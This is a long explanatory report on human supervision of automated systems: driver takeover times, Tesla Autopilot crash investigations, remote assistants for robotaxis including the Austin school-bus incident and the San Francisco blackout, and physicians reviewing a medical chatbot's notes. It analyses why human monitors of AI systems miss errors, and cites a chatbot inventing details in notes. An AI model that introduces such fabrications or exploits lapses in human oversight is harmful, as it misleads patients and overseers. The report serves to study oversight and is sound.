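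Drivers in real emergencies will probably do worse than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds suggests. Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators, and 92 of the 129 tested the same people under more than one condition, so many participants had already practised a takeover. A driver on the road may not have had to take over in years. Some experiments also left out participants who never responded, which makes the average too short.

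Most importantly, the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread, but they had no times for individual drivers and warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe. As a rough calculation, if individual times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds, and follow the skewed (log-normal) curve typical of human reactions, about 4 percent of drivers will take longer than five seconds. If a car gave everyone five seconds' notice, those drivers would not yet be in control when it reached the hazard, and others would have only just touched the brake.

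Fast responses can also be dangerous. In several of the experiments, people with little time took over quickly but braked or steered too hard. The researchers therefore recommend sensors that detect problems further ahead rather than more elaborate alarms.

### When the car gives no warning

A driver-assistance system can fail without prompting the driver to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied such failures in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In the two most relevant experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed into an obstacle while looking at it.

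*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes those 76 drives. Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV on a rural test track in Sweden, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. All participants were told that the car might not handle objects in the lane and that they had to supervise it and intervene when necessary. Sixty of the 76 also had classroom training.

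After half an hour, the car came over a crest and a stationary object appeared in the lane about 206 metres ahead. It was either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The vehicle in front hid it again a few seconds later, then swerved out of the lane when the object was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The participant's car did not brake or give an alarm. A driver braking at 7 m/s² could have taken about 1.7 seconds to react and still stopped in time, though most people who avoided the object steered around it.

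All but one of the 76 participants looked at the road throughout the final two seconds. Even so, about a third of the drivers who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Afterwards, 95 percent of them said they had expected the car to act. They saw the object but did not understand that they had to avoid it themselves.

| Trust that the car would handle the obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
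|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

The median driver with high trust began steering about 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the median driver with low trust. Both groups had shown surprise at about the same moment, more than seven seconds before reaching it, so the delay came between noticing the object and acting on it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who expect a car to brake let it get closer to an obstacle before they step in, because an obstacle that looks rapidly larger doesn't yet contradict what they expect.

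Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to the crash rate. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it.

The split by trust is less conclusive than it looks because participants rated their trust after the event. A driver who had just hit an inflatable car was likely to remember having relied on the automation. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment on an empty track, so some may have assumed the researchers would never let them hit anything. But they also had recent instructions, regular reminders to pay attention and an observer in the back seat, and most car owners have none of these. With only 76 drivers, the crash rate for this one situation could plausibly be about 19 to 39 percent.

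Drivers do much better when the car asks them to take over. Pipkorn and colleagues expected a prompt to make drivers start judging the approach to a hazard earlier. In later track drives, the car told people to resume manual control shortly before a hazard came into view, and all of them took over without hitting it. However, a car can only send that request if it has detected a reason to.

### What happened in Tesla crashes

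Evidence from public roads resembles the track results. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises the regulator's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, which combines automatic steering with a cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They excluded 377 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or the data being inconclusive. Most of the rest fell into three groups.

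| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver switched off automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people in total. Investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the 211 crashes.

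| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, nearly twice the average takeover time in the experiments. But among 135 crashes with suitable records, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 percent did not steer or steered equally late. In one March 2023 crash, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child and could have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

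NHTSA attributes the pattern to drivers who were not sufficiently engaged. That is probably right for many of the crashes, but late braking alone doesn't show whether a driver was looking at a phone or watching the hazard and waiting for the car to brake. Victor's drivers would have left much the same record. An alarm that prompts drivers to look at the road helps only those who were looking away.

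The accidental switch-offs had a different cause. If a driver turned the wheel firmly enough, Autopilot's steering shut down, but the cruise control kept the car moving. Of 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. Tesla's system resisted the driver's steering and then turned itself off, while other manufacturers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA says Tesla's approach can discourage people from taking part in the driving, and it called the company an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a permissive system.

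This evidence doesn't show how often drivers fail to catch Autopilot's errors, because the investigators studied crashes and not the cases where a driver looked up and braked in time. A crash rate is also hard to calculate. Tesla generally gets automatic notice of a crash only when it sets off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police. Tesla's published comparisons of driving with and without Autopilot typically count the same kind of crash, so they also leave out most of the less violent ones.

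### The recall and what followed it

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million vehicles, because the system's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. According to the recall report quoted by Teslarati, Tesla's remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching automatic steering on and off, and added checks on the driver, especially away from controlled-access highways and near traffic lights and stop signs. The update could also suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

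NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars, and its preliminary tests of these cars had raised concerns. Tesla had told the agency that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers can easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Inattentive drivers are probably less likely than most to turn on an extra check and leave it on.

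The 20 crashes and the installation figures aren't enough to tell whether the recall worked. NHTSA gives no mileage for the updated cars, and some crashes would happen even with a good remedy. The installation figures show only that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, nearly 99 percent, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A better test would compare how often drivers braked late before and after the update, for the same kind of hazard and the same number of miles.

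### What attention monitoring can detect

A car can monitor its driver by sensing force on the steering wheel or by tracking the driver's eyes with a camera. Force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while looking away from the road. According to NHTSA, every driver in the Tesla crashes had satisfied the monitoring that Autopilot used before the recall. Wheel sensing also raises false alarms. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described warnings to hold the wheel when their hands were already on it, and one said the system had then switched itself off.

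Watching the driver's eyes comes closer to the purpose. In the Swedish track experiments, a researcher in the back seat followed the driver's gaze on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away. Drivers who ignored the first message got a stronger one, with sound. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

But gaze might identify drivers at risk before anything goes wrong. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis of the 30 uneventful minutes, which found that 70 percent of the drivers who later crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during that time. Staring fixedly at the centre of the road and responding slowly to reminders were also associated with crashing. A monitor that tracked these habits over the whole trip could limit the automation for drivers at risk or warn them of hazards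 earlier. Nobody tested such a monitor in these experiments. The patterns also need testing on new drivers, because the researchers found them by looking back at drivers whose outcomes they knew.

How the monitor responds to an inattentive driver also matters. In an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, cited by Pipkorn's team, the car required hands on the wheel only from drivers who had ignored visual reminders. Those drivers then coped better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Avoiding a stopped car is a different task, though, and drivers whose hands are already on the wheel can correct a drift almost by reflex.

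### Professional safety drivers

A safety driver in a test vehicle is paid to watch, knows that the software is unfinished, and can receive training and rest breaks. These should all help, but the driver still has to do the job that Bainbridge considered impossible to do well for long, and the operator in Tempe did it alone.

The best-known public data on this work come from California, which has collected disengagement reports from companies that test self-driving cars there. A disengagement happens when the automated system drops out or the safety driver takes control. People often use miles per disengagement to score the software. It can mislead as a measure of how well safety drivers catch errors, because the number can be higher when they catch fewer, as an invented example with two companies shows.

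| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the software | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the safety drivers catch | 90 | 40 |
| Takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary | 10 | 10 |
| Disengagements | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the safety drivers miss | 10 | 60 |

If both companies drove the same distance, Company B would look better because it would report half as many disengagements, even though its drivers missed six times as many errors. Most missed errors cause no harm, because the other road user brakes or the lane happens to be empty, so they may not appear in any report. A company could estimate how many errors its drivers miss by having reviewers watch a random sample of road and cabin video, or by staging known hazards on a track, as the Swedish researchers did.

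Crash reports have the opposite gap, as a case in Texas shows. In December 2025, Uber began offering rides in Dallas in robotaxis supplied by Avride, an Austin company. Each car had a person on board to monitor it. In 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. A monitor was present and watching the system in every crash, according to the Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel*. On video, investigators saw the cars move into occupied lanes, fail to slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects. One crash reportedly caused a minor injury.

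The 16 crashes show that the human check failed at least 16 times, but the number of times it worked is unknown. The monitors' catch rate would be 50 percent if they had prevented 16 other crashes, and 99 percent if they had prevented 1,584. The kinds of crash are more informative than the count. A stationary object or a slowing car ahead is often visible for several seconds, so lack of time is unlikely to explain every case. Some monitors may have waited for the car to respond, as Victor's drivers did. When a car suddenly changes lanes into the vehicle beside it, the monitor has almost no time to react, and better attention would not help much.

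### The case for keeping a driver

The experiments that show the weakness of human supervision also provide the strongest evidence for it. The Swedish test car did not respond to the obstacle, but 55 of 76 drivers avoided it. An alarm could not have replaced them, because the car had not detected a problem. A person at the wheel is one of the few checks that can stop a failure the car does not detect before it does harm.

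*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's paper four decades later, objects to treating human variability as a fault to remove. People adapt to situations no designer planned for, and the paper argues that few safety measures would work if they didn't. Bainbridge would agree in part, since she also wanted to keep operators involved, with regular practice at manual control and training in general strategies for unforeseen faults. She objected to giving people a job that consists only of waiting.

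Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. A system would fit the second option if it let people steer along with it, without resisting or switching off, or if it left small corrections to the driver. It is hard to decide how much trust to aim for. The drivers with little trust did best on the track, but Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail on purpose to keep its operator alert, because the operator will stop trusting it. One Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* stopped using the automation for about a month after it suddenly braked from 80 to about 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather.

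Automatic emergency braking avoids some of this, because the person drives and the system monitors for lapses. Bainbridge likewise argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant if engineers can't provide one.

Test companies can also add a second person, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. A second person, like a second model, helps more when the two make different mistakes. Two people who have watched the same car drive well for a month will tend to trust it in the same situations, and the one without a brake pedal has to speak up and wait for the other to act. A second person probably helps most against phone use and drowsiness, which a colleague can easily notice. Uber also cut its top test speed to 25 mph, which gave its crew almost twice as long to react at any given distance as at 45 mph.

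These options are unavailable in a car that has no controls for a person to use. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis without a conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A passenger who sees a hazard cannot take over in the usual way. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicles meet federal safety standards.

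## Remote assistants for driverless cars

If nobody in the car can take over, a person elsewhere has to help. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they provide this help, and all seven replied. Their letters describe the procedure in some detail, but each company chose what to reveal, and none gave the figures needed to judge how well its remote staff perform.

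### One request from start to finish

Suppose a van has stopped in a Waymo car's lane, and the car's software can't determine whether the van is parked or about to move. The software sends a request for help, and Waymo's system assigns it to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Some requests only involve checking whether a car is empty or clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.

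The median one-way transmission time is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, according to Waymo's letter. The agent then has to take in the scene and enter an answer. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If it takes five seconds, transmission in both directions accounts for 0.3 seconds with a US agent and 0.5 seconds with an agent overseas.

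The longer delay from overseas matters little when a car has already stopped. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats it as a safety risk but acknowledges that no research has identified how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond danger level it mentions comes from research on remote driving.

Meanwhile, the software keeps driving the car and trying to resolve the request itself. If the van pulls away, the car can continue without waiting for the agent. Waymo says the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. If an answer arrives in time, the software decides whether to use it. In one example from the company, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

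The agent then returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car. These short tasks avoid the long, uneventful watching that Bainbridge thought people could not do well. But they make another problem she identified worse, because the agent has only a few seconds to understand a street they were not watching.

### The people who answer

Roughly half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. About 70 are on duty at any time. Agents retrain every six months, and an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they complete further training. Waymo measures how often agents are correct and how quickly they answer, but published no figures for either. These goals can conflict, since an agent who looks for another three seconds may be more accurate.

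In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed industry best practice. The audit covered training and procedures and included a multi-day visit to one site. Waymo does not mention any measurement of how often agents give wrong answers.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that Waymo's remote agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in the rules of the roads where its cars operate. Error rates for each site where agents work would help settle the dispute, but Waymo has not published them.

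At Waymo, only the US-based Event Response Team handles collisions, police and towing. An alert about a possible collision should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but Waymo designed its cars to pull over after a collision with or without a person's confirmation. This design carries the same risk as Cruise's rule if the car fails to detect a person underneath it.

Fatigue rules differ between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The table shows what else the companies told the senator or his staff.

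| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100 to 140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
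| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Worst case 333 ms |

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla gives its remote staff the most control. An operator can nudge a car forwards or backwards, restart its systems or give it a new destination. If nothing else works, the operator can drive the car remotely. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when the operator takes over, and cannot exceed 10 mph afterwards. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a company employee to reach it.

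At 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and the operator still needs time to react to the picture. The speed limit keeps this distance short, and Tesla says its software checks the connection's quality before accepting any command. But remote driving depends on a fast connection far more than giving advice does, and Tesla did not tell the senator how long its signals take.

Waymo has a much narrower tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

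### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The road had no central divider, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for a school bus showing these signals.

According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. Once stopped, the Waymo sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed on the Waymo's side of the road before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus.

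After the incident, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation fits the known facts very well. The agent worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the stop arms were still extended when the car moved off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would probably have shown much the same scene.

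The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a "No" could have meant either. The agent may also have had a poor view of the bus, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that there was no need to stop. These are only possibilities. In its preliminary account, from March 2026, the NTSB did not explain what the agent saw, how long they took to answer, or how the software weighed the answer against its own detection of the bus. It had not determined a probable cause. (Waymo had already recalled its software over other school-bus violations, a fix that NHTSA began re-examining in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).)

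### When a car can reject bad advice

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would not act on unsafe guidance. The Austin case shows that this is not always true. Waymo also made a narrower claim, that its software refuses unsafe *path suggestions*. This may well be correct, because the software can check a suggestion against its own sensor data and refuse it if, for example, the path would cross that of an approaching cyclist.

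The Austin agent answered a factual question, which the software had sent because its confidence was low, rather than suggesting a path. The lane ahead may have been physically clear, in which case a collision check would have found no reason to stop. A car can reject an answer only if it has independent evidence against it, and it tends to send questions when that evidence is weak.

An agent's wrong answer can override a correct estimate by the software. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are on at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 98 percent of the time. A "No" is then 49 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on (0.98 / 0.02), so it lowers the odds that they are on from 4 to 4/49, a probability of about 7.5 percent.

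Software that simply chose the more likely explanation would drive on, with a 1 in 13 chance of passing a bus that was loading children. Since waiting usually does little harm, the car should stay where it is. It could also ask a second agent before moving. If the second agent's errors were unrelated to the first's, another "No" would reduce the chance of active signals to about 0.17 percent. As with a second model, shared mistakes would reduce the benefit, and asking twice doubles the number of answers agents must give.

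One incident does not show how often wrong answers get through. Waymo's software may have rejected many mistaken answers from agents, but the company has not published a count.

### When every car asks at once

A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends a request every 30 minutes on average, and each answer takes an agent 20 seconds. That makes 100 requests a minute, enough to keep about 33 agents busy. If the requests are independent, more than 50 agents will rarely be busy at once, so a team of 70 is more than enough.

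The calculation fails if one event causes many cars to ask for help at once, a problem known as correlated demand. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across major routes. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

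Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment and each answer takes 20 seconds. Seventy agents can together give 3.5 answers a second, so they need 1,000 / 3.5 = 286 seconds, or nearly five minutes, to answer every car. The average car waits about two and a half minutes.

In a blackout, a car that has received an answer soon reaches another dark junction and may ask again. Each answer takes 20 seconds, so even with all 70 agents working continuously, each of the 1,000 cars can get one only every 286 seconds. The car spends the rest of that time driving or waiting for a free agent.

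| Driving time between requests (hypothetical) | Wait for a free agent |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Almost none |
| 4 minutes | About 26 seconds |
| 2 minutes | About 2 minutes 26 seconds |
| 1 minute | About 3 minutes 26 seconds |

The wait stays near zero until cars ask for help more than about once every four and a half minutes, and then it grows quickly. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, described a similar pattern to San Francisco supervisors. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said the cars coped at first, but requests increasingly overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months later, so the number on duty that night may have differed.

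Waymo's statement that its cars resolve most requests without an answer may be true on an ordinary day, but during the blackout on 20 December so many cars waited for a person's answer that they made the congestion worse. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could require moving particular cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately will have difficulty working out that order.

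In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need for rules on how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company has since begun giving the cars more information about regional power failures. If this lets cars cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations, it should shorten the queue in the next blackout. But it would also remove some human checks, and it will not help much if the next surge has another cause, such as a flood or an earthquake.

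Limiting the number of cars on the road would prevent a queue for remote help, whatever the cause. Zoox says in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, add staff or transfer work to another centre if needed. The letter gives no evidence of how this has worked in a real emergency. A company has to act before the queue forms, because a car that has stalled in a junction is hard to take off the road.

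### Emergency scenes

At least three stalled Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services during the blackout, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout.

City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent long periods on hold. One wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests for remote assistance. So the blackout simultaneously overloaded the cars' remote assistance and the hotline that emergency workers would use to report a stalled car.

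Even when firefighters reach a remote assistant, the assistant may not be able to help. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, leaving first responders to do it themselves. Waymo told KQED it knew of 62 cases during the blackout in which people had to retrieve its cars manually. According to SFCTA, city officials and the company agree that they rely too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

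Driverless cars also get in the way of emergency crews on ordinary days. KQED reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin the day before San Francisco's hearing on the blackout. In late May 2026, another Waymo partly blocked fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to local media cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

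On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. He described cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He rejected the idea that these are rare edge cases and said he would schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He named no companies or incidents, and gave no count that would allow a comparison with human drivers.

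Remote assistance can do little about several of the failures on NHTSA's list, because a car that doesn't recognise flares or cones won't request help. Even if the car does request help, the answer may come too late for an ambulance right behind it. A firefighter beside the car knows where it should go, but may have to explain this by telephone to a remote assistant who can only send the car advice.

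Remote driving could solve part of this problem, since an operator could move the car out of the way at walking pace or a little faster. But it would occupy the operator for longer than giving a short answer. If moving a car took two minutes, 70 operators could clear 35 cars a minute, compared with 210 short answers a minute in the earlier example. So remote driving is better suited to one car blocking an ambulance than to a citywide blackout. Firefighters would depend less on the remote queue if they had a simple way to move or redirect a car themselves, but the company would have to prevent strangers from using it.

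### What the companies have not disclosed

Markey asked how often remote staff work with a car and how often their input changes its plan. All seven companies withheld this information, for various reasons.

- Waymo said the figures were trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and plans for growth. It also argued that a raw count of requests is not a useful measure, because the software resolves most of them itself.
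- May Mobility said its rate keeps changing, and that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.
- Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information.
- Tesla left the question out of its reply and said that some of the requested information would reveal trade secrets.
- Aurora said only that the frequency varies. It treated operational details as proprietary and offered a private briefing.
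- Motional and Zoox gave no figure and no specific reason.

Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. This suggests that its software has become better at getting around them. But these figures are shares of the total, so they do not show whether its cars use remote help less often.

May Mobility is right that figures without a common definition could mislead. One company might count every question, while another counts only sessions in which a person changes the car's plan. A regulator could solve this by setting a definition. Waymo's objection is also partly reasonable, since a cautious car that often asks for help may be safer than one that rarely does. But that is a reason to publish more detail, such as how many answers change what the car does, how many are wrong, and how many of the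 wrong ones the car rejects. Waymo logs every interaction and checks samples for quality, so it should already have some of this information.

The senator also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo replied on 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident, and declined to answer because the information was confidential. Two weeks later, the NTSB published its account of the agent's wrong answer. Without that investigation, the public might not have learned that a person had told the car it could go.

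On 31 March Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He wrote that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup, but that the companies' practices need federal oversight. His office had reported finding no federal standards for this work. Some states have rules, and Zoox says it trains its remote staff to meet California's requirements.

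Waymo has also been reluctant to give numbers to state regulators. At a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January 2026, a company representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" during the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The count of 62 manual retrievals came out later.

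NHTSA has started drafting performance standards and its first major safety guidance for driverless-car developers since 2017, according to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The announcement does not mention remote assistance. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists no remote-assistance rule among the agency's initiatives, which include a proposal for optional cyan lamps to identify self-driving cars and a December workshop on the planned guidance.

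## Clinicians who review what the AI advises

A clinician who reviews a chatbot's advice usually has more time than a remote assistant for a self-driving car. But the clinician often knows only what the chatbot has recorded, and can make a correct answer worse. There are four main ways to combine clinicians and chatbots.

| Design | What the clinician works from | When they can correct an error |
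|---|---|---|
| Clinician approves each message | The conversation and the AI's draft | Before the patient gets any advice |
| Clinician watches live | The conversation as it happens | During the conversation or straight after it |
| Clinician audits a sample | Finished cases | After the patient has the advice or the drug, and only in sampled cases |
| AI checks the clinician | The patient, then an alert from the software | Before treatment, if the clinician acts on the alert |

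### Approval before the patient gets any advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that conducts medical consultations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a restricted version called g-AMIE, which questions the patient but leaves all advice to a physician. Each case goes through five steps.

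1. The chatbot asks about symptoms and medical history, drafts a list of possible diagnoses, and asks more questions to narrow the list.
2. A second AI program checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the program rewrites it, up to three times.
3. The chatbot summarises what the patient has said and asks for corrections. It then tells the patient that a physician will receive the transcript.
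4. Another program writes a structured note with the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. The physician reads the note beside the full transcript and edits whatever seems wrong. They then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor also went through the same scenario with an early-career physician and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, both under the same ban on giving advice. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

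| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

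The comparison probably makes the human interviewers look worse than they are, because they worked by text chat and under an unfamiliar rule against giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates clinicians' abilities.

The interviews had gaps that a reviewer could easily miss. Each scenario came with a list of ten warning signs to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2 percent of them, more than either human group, but never raised the rest. To catch such a gap, the reviewer has to notice that a question was never asked, though the note otherwise looks complete. In one example from the study, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

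Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could review about 17 cases in the time ten consultations take. The saving is useful but modest for a service with millions of users.

### What the physicians' edits changed

The reviewing physicians thought that, on average, 40 percent of the sections in a note needed edits that were likely to matter clinically. But across g-AMIE's 60 cases, their edits improved diagnostic quality in only four, reduced it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43.

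If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5 percent of the time. So the split is fairly weak evidence that the edits did harm overall, but stronger evidence that they did little to improve the diagnoses. The physicians also started from better drafts when g-AMIE had done the interview, which left less to correct.

A reviewer is there to protect more than the quality of the diagnosis. Reviewers often added advice about escalating to more urgent care, which could save a patient's life without changing the diagnosis. They also removed invented details. Vedadi and colleagues found that editing did less harm to the management plans, though the panel judged that in most cases the physicians had not edited the notes appropriately.

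Software compared g-AMIE's plans with the next steps recommended for the scenarios and found that they covered only 38.5 percent of those steps, slightly more than the two human groups' plans did. Wu and colleagues also found that most of the severe errors in AI advice were omissions. A reviewer who mostly corrects what the AI wrote will tend to leave omissions uncorrected.

Clinicians in some health systems already edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In trials in working clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

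Frequent editing offers some reassurance, but a clinician may shorten a draft and soften its tone without correcting a wrong dose. Reviewers are also under pressure to be quick. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, patients' messages to their care teams rose by 157 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high, and clinicians often work beyond their normal hours to answer them.

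### Watching the conversation live

In a later study, AMIE talked to real patients and gave them possible diagnoses directly while a physician watched. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston, and each chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment.

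The supervising physician followed the chat through a video call with a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. There were four grounds for stopping the conversation:

- immediate concern that someone might come to harm
- significant distress caused by the chat
- a potential for clinical harm in what the supervisor was reading
- a request from the patient to stop

When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

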